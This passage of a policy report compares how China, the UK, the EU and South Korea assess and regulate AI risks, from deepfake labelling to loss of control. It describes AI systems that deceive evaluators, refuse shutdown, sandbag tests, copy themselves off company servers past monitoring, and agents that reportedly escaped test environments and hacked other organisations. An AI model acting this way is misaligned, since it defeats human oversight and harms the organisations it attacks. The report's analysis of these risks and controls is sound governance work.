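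Measures against loss of control have moved more slowly. Version 2.0 introduced a principle of preventing loss of control and an appendix that puts human control first. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The draft guide turns this into engineering tasks. Before building a system, its owners should plan for one-click takeover by a person, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. Machines that work near people must have a manual stop. Because fault can be hard to establish when AI injures people, the guide also encourages operators to arrange immediate relief for victims of major accidents, whoever is to blame.

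On 8 May 2026, CAC and other departments issued a policy document that includes graded governance of AI agents, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* (2026). Version 3.0 followed, with an appendix on managing agents. OhmyNews compares its approach to personnel management: each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and its credentials are cancelled when it is taken out of service.

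These are good precautions for the plant agent, which might misread a sensor or follow a malicious instruction hidden in an email. They are weaker against a system that resists control. An off switch is of little use once a model has copied itself elsewhere, a danger the drafters describe. According to OhmyNews, Version 3.0 discusses models that deceived their evaluators and refused orders to shut down.

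Standards first need definitions, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of loss of control over AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. An engineer would need different tests for each.

The main documents that TC260 and other Chinese bodies had issued or drafted by late 2026 show the same imbalance:

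| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025 | Labels for AI-generated content | Mandatory standard |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Basic security of generative AI services | Recommended standard |
| GB/T 45652-2025 and GB/T 45674-2025 | Security of training data and of data annotation | Recommended standards |
| GB/T 45958-2025 | Security of AI computing platforms | Recommended standard |
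| TC260-PG-202515A | Emergency response for generative AI services | Practice guide |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Identities for AI agents | Guidance document |
| General guide to safe AI applications | Safeguards from planning to retirement, including emergency shutdown | Draft, January 2026 |
| Classification and grading of AI applications | How to assign the five levels | Call for drafters, September 2025 |

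The only mandatory standard in the table concerns labels. The grading standard matters most to the design, but the January draft guide had to cite it without a number.

### Why China's approach appeals to its supporters

Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, from biased data to human extinction, many of which have not yet produced a clear case of harm. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, says the new class of derivative risks goes beyond familiar topics such as harmful content to social structures and humanity's long-term survival.

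Revising the list every September keeps it current, and legislators would struggle to amend a statute that often. Wen points out that large models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which is why version 3.0 focuses more on agents. Wen also argues that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, so the strength of safeguards should match the risks found as the technology develops.

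The strongest argument for a graded list is that it can lead to detailed rules. Sheehan and Singer compare China's framework with the voluntary AI risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and expect China to turn its own into binding standards much faster. TC260 invited organisations to help write the grading standard ten days after it released version 2.0 of the framework. Regulators are supposed to adapt the scale to each industry, which partly addresses the Taiwanese objection that no single scale can set the right duties for every use of AI.

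### Information control, enforcement and evidence

Critics object that the framework treats political control as safety. In version 1.0, TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" alongside threats to life and property, and counted other countries' export restrictions as a risk inherent in AI systems. OhmyNews finds both concerns in version 3.0. Sheehan and Singer say control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. This makes the framework hard for a democracy to adopt in full, because the monitoring used to label forged videos and protect viewers can also help officials find and suppress true criticism.

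According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, replies that China's rules on labelling and tracing AI content are in line with American and European practice. That is a fair defence of labelling as a technique, but it doesn't address the complaint about ideological security. Sheehan and Singer don't expect content control to lose priority, but they see the new attention to open models, weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale dangers. Another government could adopt those parts without the political ones.

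Enforcement is also unclear. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped to draft version 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admits that China still lacks routine professional testing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Without those tests, outside bodies have little to verify. As in Taiwan, officials may hesitate to give a promising product a high risk grade, since version 3.0 makes AI development the first priority.

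There is little evidence behind the grades. Jia, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, call existing schemes for classifying and grading the risks of language models fragmented. They propose that human experts and AI analyse real security cases together, record each on a standard card and score it with a modified version of DREAD, a software security method that considers factors such as the damage and the number of people affected. Their scheme has three levels, high, medium and low. Basing grades on cases would improve the grading of deepfake fraud, which has many cases, but would help less with loss of control. For loss of control, TC260 would have to publish enough of its reasoning for outsiders to see why it graded an agent "major" rather than "considerable".

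## Scored emergencies, with slow-moving risks assessed separately

The UK assesses AI with the procedures it already uses for emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Officials score sudden events by likelihood and impact, and study slow changes separately, without scores. Ministers use the scores to decide which disasters the whole country should prepare for. They may have to choose between flood barriers and cyber defences, so they need a way to compare the two. Chinese companies, by contrast, use risk grades to decide how carefully to guard a single application.

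### How officials score a risk

The main document, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. Emergency planners and businesses work from a public version, the latest of which is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). According to the government, it has 95 entries, made up of 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

For each entry, the responsible department first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after officials have ruled out highly unlikely extremes. If departments chose scenarios freely, the government might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Departments must base the scenario on suitable evidence, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. They have much less evidence for a loss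 of control than for a flood, where they can use decades of river levels.

Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, they look five years ahead and rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts, they look two years ahead, because such threats change faster, and weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability.

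To judge impact, they score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combine the results. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands for likelihood and for two of the measures of impact:

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
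| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each likelihood band is about five times higher than the one below it. This lets officials plot rare and fairly common events on the same matrix of likelihood and impact. The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed two million would get the same score for deaths.

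Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the work, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Officials also rate their confidence in each score. In the register, lines extending from a risk's dot on the matrix show how uncertain its position is.

### An attack on a data centre, scored

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one of the entries added in 2026, a cyber attack on data infrastructure. In the scenario, a sophisticated attack hits one or more colocation data centres, where many organisations rent space for their servers. The attackers steal customer data and intellectual property. Disaster recovery takes days or weeks, and restoring the information could take years.

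Under the method for malicious risks, officials would ask who wants to do this, whether those people have the skill, and how well the data centres are protected. They put the chance at 5 to 25 per cent within two years, which scores 4. The scenario involves up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Those figures all fall in the third impact band, "moderate", which scores 3.

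The register's entry for a pandemic also has a likelihood of 4, but its impact is 5, because in its scenario up to half the population falls ill. A planner can see from the scores that a pandemic calls for more preparation than an attack on a data centre. The two likelihood scores are harder to compare because they cover different periods. If the chance is the same every year, a 4 means roughly 1 to 6 per cent for the pandemic and 2.5 to 13 per cent for the attack each year.

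The owner of the data-centre risk also has to show how AI affects it. The UK government notes that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out. Under the scoring method, this increases the attackers' capability. But the bands are so wide that if AI doubled the chance of an attack from 10 to 20 per cent, the score would still be 4. AI could make dozens of risks somewhat more dangerous without changing any of their scores, and because AI has no entry of its own, readers of the matrix would not see the combined effect.

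### Where each AI harm sits

AI received little space when it entered the register in August 2023. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a "chronic risk" to its national security* noted that there was no detailed assessment of how AI could threaten the country. The UK government did repeat a promise from its AI white paper to set up a central risk function to identify and monitor AI risks. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reported that Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and called for an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council. Jones, by then a minister, presented the 2026 register to Parliament.

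In between, the government published its Chronic Risks Analysis. It lists AI under technology and cyber security, disinformation under society, and fraud under security. Officials stopped scoring these risks because the usual probability estimates work poorly for widespread, lasting problems.

For slow-moving risks, the UK government gathered evidence and had experts challenge it, used workshops to imagine how each risk might develop, and mapped which risks would make others worse. It encourages businesses to do something similar. In its example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Companies try to hire more cyber defenders, but a shortage of skilled people leaves many of them exposed. Participants work out the consequences up to 20 years ahead and choose what to change now. The exercise reveals connections between risks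 that wouldn't appear in a matrix, but ministers can't use it to decide whether AI deserves more money than antibiotic resistance.

The Cabinet Office still treats deepfakes mainly as a slow-moving problem. In its July 2026 report on the resilience plan, it discusses them under longer-term challenges and warns that they spread fake news, divide communities and lower trust in public institutions.

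Influence operations have partly moved into the acute class. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced the new entry on 14 July. The entry covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, the hacking and leaking of sensitive information, and foreign involvement in any of these, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Neither the announcement nor the government's short guide to the register gives the risk a score. Scoring it would be difficult because the entry combines sudden events, such as an attack on election computers, with a decline in online information that happens over years.

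The announcement and the guide don't name loss of control among the new risks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include it. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) didn't say yes or no, but replied that the register already refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science and technology department has a separate AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis didn't describe those scenarios or say whether the public can read the department's register.

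The harms are therefore spread over three documents:

| Harm | Where officials assess it | Type of assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, including fraud with cloned voices | Chronic Risks Analysis | Description and possible futures |
| Deepfakes that mislead the public | Chronic Risks Analysis, under disinformation | Description and possible futures |
| Interference in elections | National Risk Register, since July 2026 | Acute risk |
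| AI-assisted cyber attacks | National Risk Register | Acute risk, with scores by target |
| Loss of control | Science department's AI risk register | Scenarios |

### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

In March 2026, the UK had a good deal of research on loss of control but no emergency plan that ministers were willing to describe. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister responded to a question about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control by mentioning work at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. Such research may make a loss of control less likely, but it would do little to help a hospital respond to one.

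The government announced more practical work on 12 October, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked into outside systems. In one, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced*.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. A major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and responding will require new expertise. The government is also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. The government will look at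 how to identify and report near misses, and it will extend two pilot projects in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

In a near miss, an AI agent at a water company might try to use an engineer's password and fail because the password has expired. Nobody is hurt, so the company has little reason to tell anyone. But if every water company reported such attempts, officials would learn how often agents exceed their authority and which safeguards stop them. They would also have some of the evidence needed to write a reasonable worst-case scenario.

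Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told ITPro that the announcement contained few firm commitments. The government would only "consider" protections, "explore" changes to the bill and "look at" near-miss reporting. Polo found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, and warned that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of the incidents.

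This criticism is largely fair. The pilots are substantive and planning for agents has begun, but the Cabinet Office says it still has to settle the details of any measures with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators. Polo's point about who would have to report is especially important, because a water company may see only that an unknown program entered its network, while the developer may have records showing what the agent was trying to do and whether other copies are still running.

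On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that an AI-enabled cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had taken some services offline (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the cyber bill will require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules for essential services to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Burnham also wants an international agreement under which AI developers would report incidents quickly, and hopes the G20 countries will sign it in November 2027. The UK could impose a similar legal duty on developers without waiting for the G20.

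### What the UK gains from using one system

The main advantage of the matrix is that it lets governments compare AI risks with other emergencies. A department that wants to add an AI scenario has to say what would happen, how likely it is and how many people it would hurt. Outside experts can then challenge those figures, which is easier than settling whether AI is uniquely dangerous.

Most risks also have a clear owner. The department that handles a subject day to day leads planning, response and recovery, so it already knows the companies and has the legal powers. When an emergency affects many sectors at once, the Cabinet Office leads more strongly than it did before the pandemic. This helps avoid a weakness of Taiwan's design, in which no agency can impose a decision on the others. But an AI agent that spread from a software supplier to hospitals and power companies would still involve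 at least three departments, and they would need to agree in advance who could order a shutdown.

For AI, perhaps the most useful part of the UK system is its planning for consequences that many risks share. Hospitals can practise working on paper, and water companies can arrange bottled water, without first resolving debates about machine intelligence. In 2027 the government will test its readiness for hybrid attacks, which can combine sabotage, cyber attacks and disinformation, in the country's largest home defence exercise for decades. Much of what officials learn should also help in an AI emergency. The exercise wouldn't teach them how to find and stop every copy of an agent that was still active, so the October work on agents is also needed.

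Covid-19 showed the danger of relying too much on scores. The government had long identified a pandemic as one of the gravest risks to the country, yet Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for resilience, wrote in the 2025 register that the UK had not been as prepared as it should have been. Officials had based their worst case on an illness like influenza. They have since widened it to an unknown pathogen and now consider all five routes of transmission. According to Professional Security, a trade magazine, the more general scenario should improve preparedness for most forms a pandemic might take. This is a good reason to write several different scenarios for AI, because a plan for an agent that escapes from a laboratory might be useless against one that a hospital had chosen to install.

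### Delay, secrecy and the sudden AI incident

Critics can argue that the chronic label delays emergency planning. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, another written answer, says the register focuses on events likely to occur within two to five years. Readers who see AI labelled chronic could reasonably conclude that planning can wait. More than three years passed between AI's first appearance in the register and the announcement of work on agent incidents. The label may not have caused the delay, since there were few such incidents to plan for in 2023. But Burnham now says the world is at a tipping point, which is hard to reconcile with treating loss of control as a distant problem.

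The label also affects how often officials update their work. They now reassess acute risks continually, whereas the Chronic Risks Analysis dates from July 2025. The government plans to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. That is far too slow for AI, though it may be frequent enough for demographic change. According to ITPro, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. The simplest remedy would be to update the AI chapter every few months and leave the other 25 on their present schedule.

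Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check any of this. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed description of how to disable a water company would help an attacker. The public register therefore groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots their average position, so two risks with impacts of 1 and 5 would appear together as a 3. The AI risk register is a greater concern because it contains the loss-of-control scenarios, and outside experts can't challenge assumptions they haven't seen. The National Risk Register is already a cautious public version of a secret assessment. The government could publish a similar version of the AI risk register that outlines each scenario, names its owner and gives a range of scores, but leaves out technical details that would help an attacker.

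A sudden AI incident also fits poorly into the two classes. It would be an acute event, perhaps over within hours, but its likelihood would depend on chronic changes such as more capable models and companies' growing reliance on agents. Scoring it would also be difficult because officials have to decide whether a risk is malicious. If an agent at a water company took over the pumps while pursuing a goal its owners gave it, the incident would look like an accident, since nobody intended any harm. But if the agent searched for passwords and hid its tracks, officials might do better to analyse it as they would a hostile hacker.

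The choice could change the score. Suppose there were 20 near misses of this kind a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 4 per cent (a score of 3) over the two years used for malicious risks, and about 10 per cent (a score of 4) over the five years used for accidents.

The 2026 register already includes risks with very wide margins of uncertainty, which weakens a possible argument for the present arrangement, that officials don't know enough to score loss of control and a false number would be worse than none. One such risk is "digital resilience failure", a widespread IT outage that could shut down communications, transport and financial systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts its likelihood anywhere from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic.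 Officials have also scored a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified, although they can study earlier pandemics.

An entry for a serious incident involving AI agents could have equally wide margins. One department would then be responsible for planning for such an incident, and near-miss reports would let officials narrow the margins over time. They could continue to study AI's slower effects in the Chronic Risks Analysis, just as they assess climate change there but score floods in the register.

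## Separate legal duties for synthetic media and for the most capable models

British public bodies use the risk register to prepare for emergencies, but the register places no duties on the companies that build AI. The European Union's AI Act does, with separate duties for each type of harm. Companies that make or publish synthetic media must mark and label it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must identify and reduce large-scale dangers, including loss of control.

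The main argument for this design is that different companies can prevent different harms. The maker of a video generator can put a hidden mark in every file but can't know which clips will end up in a political advertisement. The advertisement's publisher does know and can warn viewers. The developer of the underlying model is better placed than either to find out whether the model can deceive its testers. Giving developers that duty fills a gap in Taiwan's design, where the financial and health regulators each see only the products built on a model. With separate duties, legislators also don't have to decide whether deepfakes or loss of control matter more.

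The AI Act is a regional law rather than a national risk assessment. It applies in all EU member states, whose own authorities help enforce it. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it and postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 or later. The dates for the rules on deepfakes and advanced models mostly did not change.

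### Who has to label a deepfake

Article 50 of the Act sets separate duties for "providers", which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and "deployers", which use one professionally. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. They must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

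Suppose an advertising agency in Lyon uses an American video generator to show a famous footballer praising a bank. The American company has to add a mark to the file that software can detect. The agency has to add a label that viewers can see or hear, and can't rely on the hidden mark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the agency is responsible, not the designer who made the clip. If the video were obviously satire, a discreet notice that didn't spoil the joke would be enough.

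A fan who made the same clip at home and posted it for fun would have no duty to label it, because the Act doesn't cover personal use. The generator's provider would still have to mark the file. A fraudster who makes a regular living from cloned voices might well count as a deployer but won't label them, so the hidden marks matter more in such cases.

The Commission has also issued guidelines on how Article 50 applies to AI agents. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, developers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and who they are acting for. This could help a company find the owner of an agent that has exceeded its authority, provided the agent isn't hiding its identity.

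The technical details are in a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply. Others have to show compliance another way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, so there has been little time to see how well the marks survive editing and reposting.

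Labelling a fake nude picture does little for the person it depicts, so the 2026 amendments ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The text of the amendments, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers apps made for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures without much technical skill, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, filters and ways for victims to report abuse.

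The duties that bear most directly on deepfakes and loss of control are as follows:

| Duty | Who bears it | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| Put machine-readable marks in synthetic content | Providers of AI systems | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for older systems) |
| Tell viewers about deepfakes, and readers about some AI-written text | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Keep systems that make intimate images without consent off the market | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
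| Refrain from using AI to make such images | Deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026) |

National authorities do most of the enforcement on synthetic media. The Commission's AI Office takes over when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system belongs to a very large online platform or search engine. A start-up that builds a video app on another company's model would therefore usually answer to a national regulator. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

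### Which models count as the most capable

The Act's extra duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health, security or fundamental rights.

The Act's first test for which models qualify is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs). According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

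A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, just over the threshold.

Its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers who let anyone download their models have the same duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

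Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, explain how a company can meet the safety duties. The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that sign must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
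- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

### From a scenario to a release decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that can work on software for days without help. The Code requires the company to write scenarios for each risk. One scenario for loss of control might be that the model copies itself from the company's servers to a rented computer and keeps working there.

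The company then gathers evidence that isn't specific to the model, such as incident records, research papers, forecasts and expert interviews, and tests the model itself. The testers have to bring out the model's full abilities, because it might do badly without the right tools or deliberately hide what it can do. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most such tests.

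Next, the company works out how the scenario could happen. The model would need to obtain a password, get a very large file past the company's monitoring, and find somewhere to run. Suppose it manages these steps in 50, 20 and 50 per cent of realistic trials. If the steps were independent, it would complete all three in 5 per cent of attempts:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

They probably aren't independent, since a model that is good at stealing passwords may also be good at avoiding monitors. The true figure could therefore be higher. The company must also estimate how severe the harm would be. The Code allows numerical estimates, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.

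The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with "systemic risk tiers" that it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements. Suppose the next tier starts at a 10 per cent success rate and the model is below that. If better tools could double the model's success rate to more than 10 per cent within months, the company should act as though the model had already reached the tier.

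The company may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning, its test results and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must keep monitoring the model after release.

This procedure is much more detailed than anything the UK has published about loss of control, and it requires developers to record their reasoning before they know the outcome. But each company chooses its own scale, so one company's "moderate" may be another's "high". The UK's common bands avoid that problem. The AI Office receives all the reports and could convert them to a common scale, which would bring the EU closer to an overall assessment of the risk.

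### Manipulation under both sets of rules

Manipulation can fall under both the Act's duties for synthetic media and its duties for the most capable models. Suppose a foreign government uses an AI system to run thousands of social media accounts that argue with voters about an election. The system's provider should have marked the text as AI-generated. The government should disclose that AI wrote what it publishes on politics, though it won't. If the system runs on one of the most capable models, that model's developer should also have tested how well the model persuades people in long conversations and added safeguards if necessary.

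The overlap is useful because the rules apply at different points. Marks help platforms find the accounts, while the developer's safeguards may stop the model from taking part. The Code also lists false content and non-consensual intimate images among the things developers should consider when looking for further risks, so deepfakes don't fall only under Article 50.

An influence operation that used a smaller model would avoid the systemic-risk rules. Exempting smaller models may be acceptable for loss of control, if only the most capable models could escape supervision. It makes less sense for influence operations, where thousands of cheap accounts may matter more than a single brilliant argument. Against these operations, governments would still depend mainly on platforms, security services and marks on synthetic media.

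### South Korea's three sets of duties

South Korea adopted a similar design in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three separate sets of duties: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader governance duties for high-impact AI. The transparency duties include labelling AI-generated content.

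High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, such as those that help to diagnose patients or decide on loans. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of these systems must have a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise and intervene, and records of their safety measures. They must also try to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

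South Korea's safety duties start at 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, ten times the EU threshold. Operators of systems above that level may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not South Korea's safety rules. The higher threshold spares more companies the expense of compliance, but it leaves out some models that European officials think worth checking.

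The penalties are also far lighter. Park (2026), on the news site KoreaTechDesk, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the grace period covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines.

The government can argue that companies need time to understand a new law, and it has set up a support desk for them. Critics are unconvinced. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It is reasonable to delay fines in the first year of a complicated law, but harder to defend delaying investigations, because officials could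 use that year to learn which models are dangerous and whether the labels work.

### The first enforcement cases in Europe

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The first test came immediately, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the AI Office asked them for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to the French technology site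 KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Officials want to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were studying the replies. The Commission could fine each company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it hasn't yet imposed any penalty.

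The companies may be able to argue that the Act didn't apply. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. But Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The mention of development suggests that legislators didn't mean to exempt it completely.

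A Commission official offered a compromise, according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* on the Italian site Punto Informatico. The Commission won't apply the rules while a model is being tested, but will if the model escapes and affects the EU market. This gives developers a financial reason to contain their tests. But a rule that takes effect after an escape protects poorly against loss of control, because the damage might be irreversible. An agent that attacked only Australian companies might also fall outside the Act.

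Supporters of the Act can reply more convincingly by pointing to the Code, which both companies signed. It covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and requires measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. But a company can avoid those commitments by refusing to sign. Some models may also never go on sale, and although the Act's preamble covers models with systemic risk even if a company uses them only internally, a developer that kept its most capable model in the laboratory could still cite the exclusion for research and development before a model reaches the market. The simplest solution would be to amend the Act to require developers to contain and monitor any model above the threshold from the start of testing.

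### Developers as judges of their own models

Even after release, the system depends on companies that have a strong reason to judge their own models favourably. The developer writes the risk scenarios, sets the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A cautious finding could delay a product worth billions of euros while a competitor launches its own.

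The practical case for putting developers in charge is that they know how they trained the model, have the computers to test it, and can fix what they find. A government would need years to build equivalent teams. The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model. After release, developers must give independent evaluators free access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

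The Code lets a company skip outside testing before release in two cases. The first is when the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, which is sensible. The second is when the company searches early and fails to find a qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as an adequate search. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty, but it decides how much. The second exception is too generous, particularly for loss of control, where few people may have the skills to test for it. The AI Office could keep a list of approved evaluators and assign one whenever a company can't find its own.

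The Commission's new powers let officials check a company's report instead of taking it on trust. If officials use these powers regularly, self-assessment could work much as it does in company accounting, where managers prepare the figures and outsiders check them. Checks that begin only after an AI agent has hacked someone will come too late to prevent the harm.

### Compute as a rough measure of danger

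Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A numerical threshold also leaves less room for argument than a word such as "advanced".

But compute measures how much calculation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. The model with 200 billion parameters crossed the EU threshold with 10 trillion tokens of training data. With 8 trillion tokens, it would need only 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and fall outside the presumption, though the two versions might be almost equally capable. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. And a model can become more dangerous without further training if its owner gives it more computing time per answer, new tools or access to a power station's controls.

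According to the Act's text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its effects are comparable, and it must adjust the threshold when improvements in algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as currently under review.

Raising the compute threshold would save work for companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but small models with dangerous capabilities could escape assessment. It would be safer to require a short set of standard tests for models above a compute threshold, and a full assessment only for those whose results warrant it. Officials would still need the power to designate individual models, because they would learn of a dangerous model below the threshold only if somebody reported it.

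## Assessing only harms that already have evidence

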